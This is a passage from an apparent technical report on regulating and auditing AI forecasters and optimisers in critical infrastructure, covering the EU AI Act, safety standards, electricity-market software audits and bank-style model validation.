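The presence of a human operator can't explain the difference. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement doesn't by itself affect classification, because it doesn't change what a system is for. It matters only when a supplier claims an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and even then adding a human check isn't enough to qualify. A grid company with an anomaly detector could therefore find examples both for and against classifying it as high-risk. Until the Commission clarifies the point, the safer course is to treat a detector as high-risk if operators use its output to decide on load, stability or shutdowns while the grid is running.

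The presence of a backup may explain more of the classifications in the table than directness does. The Commission tells assessors to consider whether another system would prevent the damage anyway. It lists detecting the need for maintenance as a possible safety function, yet it excludes a program that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The Commission mentions no backup in the sewage example, which may be why it includes that system, although it doesn't give this reason.

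Even this reading has an exception. A traffic-analysis program is not high-risk, partly because traffic systems can function without it. But a program that detects heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, even though the Commission describes it as an extra that is not needed to manage the bridge, "comparable to an emergency button".

### The case for and against requiring direct harm

The Commission has a reasonable case for requiring a direct link. It notes that the Act is modelled on product-safety law, which covers products such as fire alarms and pressure sensors, and says that the heavy duties should apply only to a limited set of uses. Almost any program in a control room can contribute to an accident through a long enough chain of events, so without some limit the high-risk class would include even spreadsheets for scheduling engineers' leave.

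The number of steps between an error and the harm is a poor guide to how likely or serious the harm is. The Commission's account of the 15-minute forecasts shows this. It excludes the forecasts even though it accepts that an error could mislead both the operator and the market, which could affect grid stability and result in a malfunction in the electricity supply.

In the three-plant example from the previous section, underestimating demand cost about 230 times as much as overestimating it. A rule based on directness treats the two errors alike, because in both cases the forecaster only supplied a number, which the optimiser used to produce the plan.

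The outage-warning example has the same weakness. The Commission notes that if the program wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". This addresses false alarms, the less harmful kind of error, but not outages the program fails to predict. On the first day, a missed warning leaves the control room no worse off than if it had never bought the program. That is less true after three years, once staff have learned to rely on the program and perhaps stopped looking for the signs themselves.

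Real utilities also face errors with unequal consequences. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* (2026) quotes the finance chief of Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, as saying that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift its power needs by about 100 MW. Running short on a very cold or hot day could cost the utility up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. The example partly supports the Commission, because the utility would lose money but its customers would still have electricity. The argument for high-risk status depends on the days when no emergency power is left to buy.

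The Commission also gives little weight to a power cut in itself. It says traffic optimisation is outside the class because such a system may affect "the availability of services" without being responsible for physical harm. Yet it also says the whole category is meant to prevent large-scale danger to life and health and appreciable disruption to social and economic life. A blackout on a freezing night can cause both without damaging any equipment.

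For a demand forecaster, much depends on whether other systems handle the core safety functions, which an auditor can test. Suppose the three-plant operator requires available capacity to exceed forecast demand by 8%. With a forecast of 920 MW, the operator needs about 994 MW. Plants A and C can produce 1,000 MW together, so the plan passes and plant B stays off. When demand reaches 1,050 MW, the operator is 50 MW short. A forecast of 1,050 MW would have raised the requirement to 1,134 MW and forced the operator to start B. The reserve requirement is calculated from the forecast, so it isn't a separate safeguard and fails whenever the forecast is far enough below actual demand.

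Unlike the reserve rule, a relay that disconnects a line when the measured current gets too high is a separate safeguard, because it needs no forecast. But it protects the line, not the customers at the end of it. Before accepting that a forecaster is outside the high-risk class, an auditor should therefore list the safeguards the operator has in mind and find out which depend on the forecast.

Some forecasters may fall in the class even under the Commission's narrow reading. The draft counts a program as a safety component if it supervises another system that performs a safety function, or if it directly limits physical damage. A forecaster that uses predicted wind to set how much current a line may carry comes much closer to meeting this definition than one that predicts demand. The draft gives no example of a forecaster that sets line limits.

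The European Commission classifies several AI systems as one system if they jointly have a material influence on a decision. A module that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption, so developers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into modules. A forecaster that feeds a program for disconnecting districts during a shortage would probably be classified together with that program. This is less certain if the program is an ordinary optimiser that doesn't count as AI, because the Commission wrote the rule for combinations of AI systems.

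### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A grid company that builds and uses its own forecaster is both. A company that buys a forecaster can also become its provider if it changes what the system is for. This could happen if the company connects a forecaster sold for cost planning to an automatic shutdown procedure.

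The provider of a high-risk system must build it to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system is working. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That may be too short for planning, since some of ERCOT's pricing errors could go undetected for longer. The Act also doesn't explicitly require the logs to contain the complete forecast that the optimiser received, which is the record an auditor most needs.

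The transparency duty is meant to let deployers interpret the system's output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the known conditions in which the system could become unsafe. Because the Act doesn't specify which metrics to use, a provider could report a low average error for a forecasting model that does badly on the few evenings that matter.

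The system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A Disapprove button like the one in the Texas control room would meet part of the duty, but someone would also have to know when to press it.

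These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as trains and aircraft. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted an amending law on 16 June that postponed it, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

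In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that the rules cover a system put into service before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly from that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The draft came out before the amendment became law, so an operator that relies on the 2026 cut-off should confirm it in the amended Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change against the original text. If engineers refit a forecasting model every month, the operator should decide before an audit when routine retraining becomes a significant design change.

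If the final guidelines keep the May examples, most of the forecasters described here will have none of these duties. Operators can still ask for them in contracts. The European Commission expects some operators to buy systems built to the high-risk standard for security or liability reasons, whether or not a government has designated those operators as critical.

### Guidance and rules outside the EU

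US federal law has no high-risk class of this kind. The mandatory check of next-day plans in *Operations Planning* applies regardless of which software produced the plan. Most AI-specific material in the US is voluntary, and some of it concerns other tasks. For example, a North American white paper on AI in real-time grid operations excludes planning.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. The principles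 are not binding, and they don't give separate tests for forecasters and optimisers. They are still useful to an auditor because they apply whether or not a program counts as a safety component, so an operator that follows them has to consider failure even for a demand forecaster that the EU's draft would exclude.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, is preparing more specific advice. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced the project in April in a two-page concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. The profile will help infrastructure operators apply NIST's general framework for managing AI risk and explain their requirements to suppliers. The note creates no duties. In it, Sheh and Stanley ask for suggestions and list examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy.

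That list has separate entries for prediction and optimisation. For systems that predict and maintain stability, the desirable feature is "verifiable performance guarantees". For optimisation systems, it is that they "degrade gracefully and transparently" in bad conditions and alert the people supervising them. This is the closest that any of the official documents comes to setting different requirements for the two parts, but it links guarantees to prediction, and a guarantee in advance is more realistic for an optimiser than for a forecaster. Another example in the note, AI for monitoring plants and facilities, suits forecasters better because it includes a check on whether conditions have moved outside the range in which the system was verified. Sheh and Stanley present the examples only as illustrations, not as a complete scheme. The profile would be more useful for planning systems if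 it called for that range check on every forecaster and proof of feasibility from every optimiser.

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose that governments and companies apply established practices for managing risky technology to AI in infrastructure now, while changing course is still practical. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which brought security problems they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace some workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

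The comparison with the internet is an analogy and doesn't show that forecasters or optimisers carry risks of the same size. But the point about timing is convincing for records, because engineers can easily arrange to store each forecast when they first connect the two programs, and they can't recover unsaved forecasts later.

New York has gone beyond voluntary guidance. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their AI policies and procedures. Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are due twice a year, starting 60 days after the order, and that utilities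 must state whether each model is generative AI or classical machine learning.

The order, as quoted by Utility Dive, defines an AI system broadly as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Unlike the EU definition, this wording does not require the system to infer how to produce its output. It clearly covers a demand forecaster, and it seems to cover an ordinary optimiser too, since an optimiser recommends a plan for an objective that somebody chose. A New York utility may therefore have to report a program that in Europe would not be high-risk, or would not even count as AI.

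The reporting duty is binding, but it only requires utilities to disclose information. The commission says it will compare their procedures with commonly accepted governance frameworks, but so far it has not told them to test their forecasts or store the optimiser's inputs. The categories it asks about also fit planning poorly, because a conventional optimiser is neither generative AI nor machine learning. The order is addressed to utilities, so it may not cover the most important optimiser in the state, which a separate grid operator uses to schedule power stations across New York.

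## Choosing standards and learning from existing audits

New York's regulator plans to compare utilities' procedures with accepted governance frameworks. Auditors elsewhere will usually need similar frameworks for comparison, because the laws contain few tests for planning software. Many standards are available, but their certificates mean very different things. A certificate may mean that an expert compared a program with its written specification, or only that a company has an AI policy and follows it. Several of the standards are unfinished or under revision, so an audit plan should name the edition it uses.

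### Safety standards written for conventional software

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, which concerns equipment that must work to keep people safe, such as a relay that disconnects an overloaded line. The 2010 edition defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, level 1 allows at most one failure in every ten times it is needed, and level 4 at most one in 10,000. Software developers have to produce requirements, designs, reviews and test results, and link each test to the requirement it covers.

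This suits an optimiser better than a demand forecaster, because an engineer can write down an optimiser's limits as requirements, while no developer can guarantee a forecaster's predictions. The 2010 edition also lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

European railways have a related software standard, EN 50716, which in 2023 replaced separate standards for signalling and on-board software. It requires people other than the developers to check the software, with more independence at higher safety levels. A program that proposes a new order of trains after a breakdown will often need only a low safety level, because a separate signalling system keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. An assessor could approve all the safety software on a railway without checking whether the rescheduling program causes needless delays.

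### Standards for learned components

ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It contains no requirements, but it usefully separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that can only affect one indirectly, and from AI that engineers have isolated well enough to have no effect. In the three-plant example, the operator calculated the reserve requirement from the demand forecast, so it could not claim that the forecaster was isolated from that safeguard. The report also classifies the technology used by whether existing safety methods are enough, extra methods could fill the gaps, or no known methods can. ISO and IEC have been preparing a follow-up with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

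Aviation has gone further in describing how to build a learned component that an authority could approve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its approach, called learning assurance, in a concept paper last updated in March 2024. The developer first defines the conditions in which the model will operate, then shows that the data represent those conditions, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and checks that the installed model behaves like the one that passed the tests. The paper covers systems that assist people or team with them, and it applies to air traffic management as well as aircraft. In November 2025 EASA turned part of this work into a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07.

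EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing a matching process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in late 2025, so an auditor should check for a final edition before citing it. Learning assurance would suit an air traffic forecasting model well, because much of it concerns whether the training data match the conditions of use. It is less useful for an optimiser that has learned nothing from data.

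The European Cooperation for Space Standardization published a handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It helps engineers fit data preparation, training and testing into the usual process for developing space software. It gives only guidance, so a satellite company cannot fail an audit against it unless a contract makes parts of it compulsory.

### Management systems and the AI Act's standards

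ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. Auditors look at the organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and a company that passes can get a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for the forecaster and reviews it. But a company could hold one while its forecaster underestimated demand on every hot evening, because the auditor examines how the company manages AI and doesn't need to measure the forecaster's errors.

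The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act that cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. The work ran past its original 2025 deadline. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. Until then, following the standard brings no such presumption, but operators can still use a draft to decide what evidence to start collecting. The standards are meant for high-risk AI of every kind, from recruitment to power supply, so they are unlikely to specify an acceptable error for a demand forecast.

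### Certifying market software in Western Australia

Electricity markets offer more practical experience, because the software that schedules power stations also determines who gets paid. Before Western Australia's wholesale market opened, the bodies in charge hired PA Consulting to certify that the software followed the market rules, according to *Compliance and audit* by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). AEMO now runs the market and appoints an auditor every year. The auditors have long assessed the software and its management separately. PA Consulting (2015), for example, gave one opinion on whether the software complied and another on the processes for managing it.

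*Independent Assurance Report on AEMO's Compliance with the WEM Rules* (Bowmaker and Paul, 2020) describes what AEMO had to do with software that determined prices, ran auctions or calculated payments. AEMO had to record which version produced each set of results, and what had changed between versions and why. It had to keep each version usable for at least a year after that version's last results came out, so that somebody could reproduce them. It also had to test new versions, have them independently certified as complying with the market rules, and make suppliers provide documentation detailed enough for an audit. A change counted as a new version only if it could materially affect prices or quantities.

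The certifier checks whether the code in each release correctly implements the formulas in the rules. The annual auditor then looks for significant changes that have no certificate. Bowmaker and Paul listed 26 releases between April 2019 and April 2020. They judged that 14 could materially affect prices or quantities, and all 14 had certificates.

Bowmaker and Paul wrote that all 14 certificates came before release, but their own list dates five of them after release, one by 17 days. The certifiers may have finished testing before they signed, but the dates don't show whether they did. Elsewhere in the report, Bowmaker and Paul made an exception to prior certification for one settlement program, from version 3.4.18 onwards. Their firm had issued the certificates itself, after running its own tests or reviewing AEMO's, so in this part of the audit it was checking its own work.

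The simplest and most revealing test was a request to reproduce one month of results from a program that calculates capacity payments. The auditors made the request on 10 March 2020, and five months later AEMO still hadn't reproduced the results. A data backup had failed, and because AEMO had no check for failed backups, it found out only when the auditors made their request. AEMO considered restoring the data largely by hand but decided against it because of the cost to the market. Bowmaker and Paul rated the finding low risk, which seems generous, because an operator that can't reproduce a result will struggle to defend it in a dispute.

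AEMO's demand forecasts were outside the certified software. The auditors reported no compliance findings against that software, but a finding still open from the previous year rated AEMO's forecasting as high risk. Two of its forecasting methods were becoming less accurate as solar generation grew. One recommendation was to develop a way to assess forecast accuracy, which suggests AEMO didn't have an adequate one. AEMO introduced a new forecasting system in June 2020 and continued to work on accuracy.

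Bowmaker and Paul also found that the load forecasts AEMO published did not always reflect its best estimate. They wanted AEMO either to improve its forecasting until staff rarely had to override it for several periods in a row, or to find a way to publish the alternative forecasts. They rated AEMO's implementation of one group of constraints on generators as high risk because the design threatened the security of the power system. Certifying that the code follows the market's formulas would not have revealed either problem.

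### What later audits stopped checking

The Economic Regulation Authority's *Report to the Minister for Energy* for 2019–20 described several calculation errors by AEMO, including wrongly applied loss factors, which account for energy lost on the way to customers. AEMO promised better certification of the software for dispatch and settlement but accepted that a heightened risk of breaking the rules remained.

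The annual audit now examines the software less closely. For the year to June 2025, PwC tested only AEMO's controls for obtaining certificates. It didn't repeat the dispatch engine's calculations and accepted no responsibility for the certifiers' work. Its report, which appears in the Economic Regulation Authority's *Report to the Minister for Energy* (2026), gives limited assurance. This means PwC relied mainly on enquiries and small samples and concluded that, apart from weak control over who could access AEMO's computer systems, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure.

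This division of labour arguably makes sense, because a general auditor would waste effort by repeating a specialist's certification work every year. But it relies on the certificates, and PwC had reported in the previous year's audit that a dispatch engine module that calculates network risk had none. AEMO's managers said the certifiers had covered the underlying calculations and would consider the module in the next round, but AEMO had not formally documented why the module was uncertified. AEMO has since written a framework for deciding what needs certification, and the finding is now closed. The closing note describes the framework but does not mention a certificate for the module.

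PwC also found that AEMO's reporting of relaxed constraints was incomplete. AEMO may relax constraints when no plan satisfies them all, and every quarter it must publish how many it relaxed, how often and of what type. At the time of the audit, it had published only four of 42 relaxed constraint types, because it had limited what the database captured to save storage. PwC rated this low risk too, but anyone using the published data to see how often plans broke limits would have missed the other 38 types. AEMO planned to correct this in a software release in August 2025.

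AEMO itself reported two more relevant breaches that year. One of its certificates didn't cover everything it should have, and its written description of the dispatch algorithm no longer matched the market rules. An auditor could find that the code matched the outdated description and still approve a program that broke the rules. Somebody has to check the description against the market rules before using it as the standard for the code.

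AEMO's release notes show some of the errors that reached the live system. *WEM Dispatch Engine 3.0.3* (2023) describes a mistake in calculating congestion rental, an amount that should depend only on network constraints. The mistake dated from 1 October 2023, the day the redesigned market began. *WEMDE 3.1.4 & WEMDE-UI 2.6* (2025) describes a later bug in how the optimiser handled an input. The engine failed if the figure it received for small-scale solar generation exceeded the maximum in a model of the grid's frequency. AEMO fixed this by capping the figure passed to that model. The engine now keeps running, but the frequency model may use a lower figure than the engine received, so an auditor needs a record of both.

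### New Zealand's narrower list

In New Zealand, the Electricity Authority's *Part 3 market operation service providers* (2024) requires companies that provide core market services to arrange audits of their software. The *Electricity Industry Participation Code 2010* (2010) counts the company that operates the power system as one of these providers. That company's contract with the regulator, the *System Operator Service Provider Agreement 2016* (2016), defines "auditable software" as the program that schedules and prices generation, a tool that manages reserves, upgrades, and anything else later agreed or determined to belong on the list. The list doesn't name any forecasting software.

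The criterion for the scheduling program is exact. Robinson Bowmaker Paul's *vSPD audit opinion* certifies that version 3.0.4 of vSPD, the regulator's own version of the program, complies with version 11.2 of the written formulation "in all material respects". Because the opinion gives both version numbers, another expert could repeat the comparison years later. The opinion doesn't cover the quality of the demand figures that people feed into the program.

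The regulator, the Electricity Authority, observed in its *Review of System Operator Performance 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2023* that most of the software the system operator used was not on the auditable list. It didn't ask for full audits of these programs, but it wanted the operator's process audits to check their inputs, confirm that their outputs were as expected and make sure they worked as specified, especially if staff rarely used them. It also wanted regular reviews of how staff enter data by hand. The operator could do these checks internally, which makes them less independent than certification, but they cover the point where a correct forecast can become a wrong input.

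### Validating a forecaster the way banks do

Banks face a problem closer to the forecaster's. A model that predicts how many borrowers will default has no fixed equations to satisfy, so someone has to judge whether its approach makes sense and then compare its predictions with what happens. US regulators have had guidance on this since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

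The central idea is "effective challenge", in which experts who can be objective criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed. Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses the model. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validation, but should tell the people affected about the model's limits and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

The regulators divide validation into three parts, which are easy to apply to a demand forecaster. Conceptual soundness concerns the design, assumptions and choice of data, so a validator might ask whether a model trained on mild summers can handle a heatwave. Where a theoretical review of a complex model is impractical, the regulators accept interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what happened, and large or persistent errors may lead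 the bank to adjust or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks for changes that make the model less reliable. For a grid, these could include a new data centre or rapid growth in rooftop solar.

Operators that buy their forecasts can also use the bank regulators' advice on outside suppliers. A vendor may keep its code and training data secret, but the regulators still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. A grid operator can do the same with a purchased wind forecast if it saves each forecast as first received.

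The guidance also distinguishes validation from audit. A bank's internal auditors generally check whether the validation was rigorous and whether the bank followed its own policies, rather than validating the model again. A power company could have engineers outside the forecasting team validate the model and an external auditor review their work. This would avoid the weakness in Western Australia's 2020 audit, where the same firm issued the certificates and then relied on them.

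Optimisers fit the banking approach less well. The regulators define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and they exclude rule-based software without such theories. An optimiser that minimises cost arguably rests on economic theory, but it produces a plan rather than an estimate. Comparing the plan with later events would also mix the optimiser's errors with the forecaster's. The part of the guidance that does apply to the forecaster and optimiser together concerns aggregate risk, where several models depend on each other or share data and assumptions.

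Banks don't have to follow this guidance. The regulators wrote that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on such models. Most forecasters described here are ordinary statistical or machine-learning models, so the guidance would cover them if a bank used them.

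### Ranking systems by what could go wrong

No operator can examine every program equally closely, so an auditor also needs a way to set priorities. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory suggest ranking programs by the consequences of failure. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an assessment for the US Department of Energy, they considered how 11 uses of AI in power grids might fail under ten kinds of attack on machine-learning systems listed by the security organisation OWASP. They then rated the consequences from green to red on nine criteria, including the size and length of a power cut, danger to life, cost, damage to equipment and how hard it would be for people to reason about the system.

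In their worked example, Stewart and colleagues rate predicting when equipment needs maintenance as green and locating faults as orange. They rate autonomous control of the grid as red because false measurements could make the system disconnect parts of the grid unnecessarily. They want the most testing, monitoring and contingency planning for red uses. They warn that the same use can deserve a different rating at another company, depending on how much staff there rely on it.

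They describe several ways a forecast error could reach the plan. An attacker could falsify weather data and leave the operator short of reserves, or change the forecast after the model has produced it. A model bought from a supplier could contain a hidden flaw that makes it underestimate peaks. Errors can also arise without an attacker. If staff correct forecasts by hand and engineers then train the model on the corrections, the model can learn the staff's biases and repeat them in similar conditions.

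The assessment also breaks down a system's performance into availability, accuracy and speed. This helps with planning because a forecast can be accurate and still arrive too late. If the wind forecast stopped updating, as ERCOT warned it could, that would be an availability problem, and an auditor who looked only at average error might never find it. Stewart and colleagues apply the same analysis to the decision not to use AI. They rate going without it as high-consequence for detecting faults, since manual searches may take longer and leave dangerous lines undetected, but low-consequence for predictive maintenance.

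The ratings are expert judgements about consequences, with no estimate of how often each failure would happen. An auditor who used them alone might spend weeks on an unlikely attack and ignore a routine bias. The ratings also focus on attacks and barely cover ordinary forecasting errors. Stewart and colleagues warn elsewhere that a wrong forecast of load or renewable generation could leave the grid short of reserves, but the only general forecasting risk in their ratings table is that models become less accurate over time. The appendices also need careful reading, since the text under cybersecurity operations, for example, describes thermostats and household occupancy, which clearly belong to a different use. The method is worth copying, but each operator should fill in the table again for its own system.

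Stewart and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to test whether AI is safe to use on a grid under all conditions. Power companies can borrow methods from the market audits and the banks, but satellite operators have less to draw on. The ECSS handbook helps them develop a learned traffic forecaster, but it doesn't set limits for forecast errors on a communications network or criteria for sharing a beam between areas. It would be sensible for them to validate the traffic forecaster the way banks validate their models, and to have an outsider certify the scheduler against a written formulation that includes the rule for leftover time slots.

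| Standard or practice | Part it fits best | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Optimiser, if it performs a safety function | Whether forecasts are accurate or plans are cheap | 2010 edition |
| EN 50716 (rail) | Optimiser | Whether a safe plan causes needless delay | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Whole system | Sets no requirements | Published 2024, follow-up in preparation |
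| EASA's learning assurance | Forecaster | Optimisers that don't learn from data | Formal proposal, November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Forecaster | Optimisers that don't learn from data | Draft in late 2025 |
| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Forecaster | Error limits and fair sharing of satellite capacity | Published 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whole system, through the organisation that runs it | The quality of any particular forecast or plan | Published 2023, certification available |
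| Standards for the AI Act | Whole system, if it is high-risk AI | Error limits for particular kinds of forecast | First public comment stage in October 2025 |
| Certification of market software | Optimiser | Forecasts and other inputs | In use in Western Australia and New Zealand |
| Version records and reproducible results | Interface and optimiser | Whether the inputs were right | Part of Western Australia's market rules |
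| Input and output checks requested in New Zealand | Interface | Independence, since the operator may do them itself | Requested in the 2022–23 review |
| Bank model validation | Forecaster | Whether the optimiser found a good plan | Revised April 2026, voluntary |
| Idaho consequence assessment | Whole system | How likely each failure is | Published September 2025, voluntary |

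## Separating the forecaster from the optimiser and recording each decision

An outsider can validate a forecaster and certify an optimiser separately only if the operator can show which program produced which number, and many operators may be unable to do so. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why, though this is one person's judgement rather than a survey finding. New York's regulator noted that the extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. This is weaker evidence, because a utility can keep good records that its regulator has never seen.

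In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) calls for "an auditable record of how outputs were generated and used" in major investment decisions. Ofgem's earlier summary, *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026), says engineers need to see what a system changed and why. People in the industry clearly want such records, but that doesn't show how often they are missing. The firmest evidence is still the 2020 audit in Western Australia, where the market operator could not reproduce a month of its own results, though one audit can't show what share of utilities would fail the same test.

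### Drawing the boundary

The forecaster may pass the optimiser only quantities that the operator has declared in advance, each with a name, a unit and a definition. The optimiser may not take predictions from any other source.

To apply the rules, an auditor lists everything the optimiser reads and classifies each item as a measurement, a choice or a prediction. A power station's present output is a measurement, and the cost an operator assigns to an unserved megawatt-hour is a choice. Tomorrow's demand is a prediction, and so are some numbers that look like fixed limits. For example, if an operator sets a line's capacity from the expected wind, that capacity has to be passed to the optimiser as a declared forecast. In Texas, power companies' statements about which units they expect to have available are also predictions, although people make them.

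Some constraints combine a choice with a prediction. California's grid operator, CAISO, keeps operating reserves in case it suddenly loses a power source. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) explains that the day-ahead requirement is typically the greatest of 6.3% of forecast load, 10% of forecast output from certain solar plants, and the largest single loss. Until April 2024, the solar share was 15%. Suppose the load forecast is 30,000 MW, the solar forecast is 15,000 MW and the largest single loss is small. The current rule requires 1,890 MW and the old one 2,250 MW. An auditor who finds 2,250 MW in a plan from 2025 can trace it to the outdated 15% only if the operator stored the percentages and the forecasts separately.

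The forecaster can also break the rules by giving the optimiser advice. If it sends a flag that means "start plant B", an auditor cannot check the flag against a later measurement, and the decision is made in a program that nobody checks for cost.

Engineers can enforce the boundary by having the forecaster write to a table that rejects undeclared fields, and by giving the optimiser no connection to weather services or other models. To test the boundary, an auditor can switch off the forecaster and give the optimiser a stored forecast. If the optimiser fails to run or returns a different plan, its settings have changed or it is getting information from elsewhere. Planning software improvised over the years will often fail this test. *Decisionhouse* (2026), which proposes building optimisation into database software, calls the accumulated burden of such systems "decision debt".

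When the forecaster and optimiser are separate programs, the optimiser can't use anything the forecaster computes but doesn't pass on. Merging them avoids this loss but leaves no interface to inspect.

### What the forecaster can pass

A single number, such as 920 MW, is the easiest forecast to audit because there is one value to compare with one outcome, but it leaves out all the uncertainty. In the three-plant example, the right decision depended on whether the chance of very high demand was above 0.43%, which can't be worked out from 920 MW alone. Single-number forecasts remain common. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* that grid operators often schedule for one expected outcome and then check whether the plan would survive various failures.

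Quantiles keep the uncertainty about each quantity, and they are easy to check by counting, since demand should stay below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. But they don't record how quantities vary together. If two wind farms each have a 10% chance of producing less than 60 MW, their quantiles at that level are the same whether or not their outputs are related. The chance that both produce less than 60 MW is 1% if they are independent and 10% if the same calm weather always affects both.

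A quantile also needs an exact definition. CAISO's market monitors repeated the calculation behind a margin that operators could add when committing extra plants a day ahead. The version labelled "50th percentile" was meant to cover 50% of forecast errors but covered 74%. One reason is that each hour has four quarter-hour errors, and the method predicts the largest of them. The method's requirement averaged about 700 MW, roughly 850 MW above the −150 MW that would have covered half the errors. The version for the 97.5th percentile was based on only four or five observations at the extreme.

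A scenario is one complete possible future, with a value for every wind farm in every hour. A set of scenarios can include futures in which two farms fail together, and an auditor can run the plan through each one to see what it costs and which limits it breaks. But a small random sample can easily miss rare events. If a forecaster draws 20 scenarios at random, there is an 82% chance that none contains an event with a probability of 1%. *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (2026) reports that existing methods still have difficulty representing how uncertainties at many locations are related.

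A wide spread of scenarios can also be misleading. *Navigating the Safety-Fidelity Trade-off* (2026) compared three models that forecast voltages on a test version of the Polish grid. One produced varied scenarios, but the variety reflected a bias because several scenarios had evening voltages that were too low. Another's scenarios jumped from step to step and lost much of the connection between one period and the next. An auditor needs every scenario, its probability and the rule for discarding scenarios.

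In robust optimisation, the forecaster passes the optimiser a range of values, and the optimiser looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints for all of them. *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization for Two-Stage Robust Microgrid Operation* (2026) builds the range from quantiles, with the median as the central forecast. The range doesn't show which of its values are likely, or how bad the outcomes outside it could be. But an auditor can check whether the outcome fell inside the range and whether the plan satisfies the constraints at the worst point in it.

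If each wind farm has its own range, the combined range includes the case where all of them are at their lowest at once, even if the weather makes that nearly impossible. The operator then pays for protection it doesn't need. Stratigakos and colleagues train a model to learn the location and shape of a joint range, then fix the model and set the size of the range with a single number. They choose that number by testing how often the resulting plans break operating limits, rather than how often outcomes fall outside the range. On two test grids, this generally lowered costs and brought reliability closer to the target.

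The single size setting is easy to audit, but it depends on the network limits that applied during calibration, so an auditor should check that those limits haven't changed since. A larger range isn't always safer, because the optimiser may choose a different plan, which can fail in a case where the plan for the smaller range would have worked.

An operator should generally pass the optimiser the simplest form of the forecast that contains what the decision depends on. For plant B, the probability of high demand is enough. For two wind farms on the same line, the optimiser needs scenarios or a joint range.

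### A satellite plan that an outsider can rebuild

Suppose a satellite serves three beams, with forecast demand of 4, 3 and 2 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for the next planning period. Its total capacity is 8 Gbit/s, so it will leave at least 1 Gbit/s of demand unmet. The third beam carries emergency traffic, and the operator gives unmet demand there three times the weight. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the unmet demand in each beam, the optimiser's task is:

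**minimise *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 3*u*₃, with the capacity given to the three beams adding up to at most 8.**

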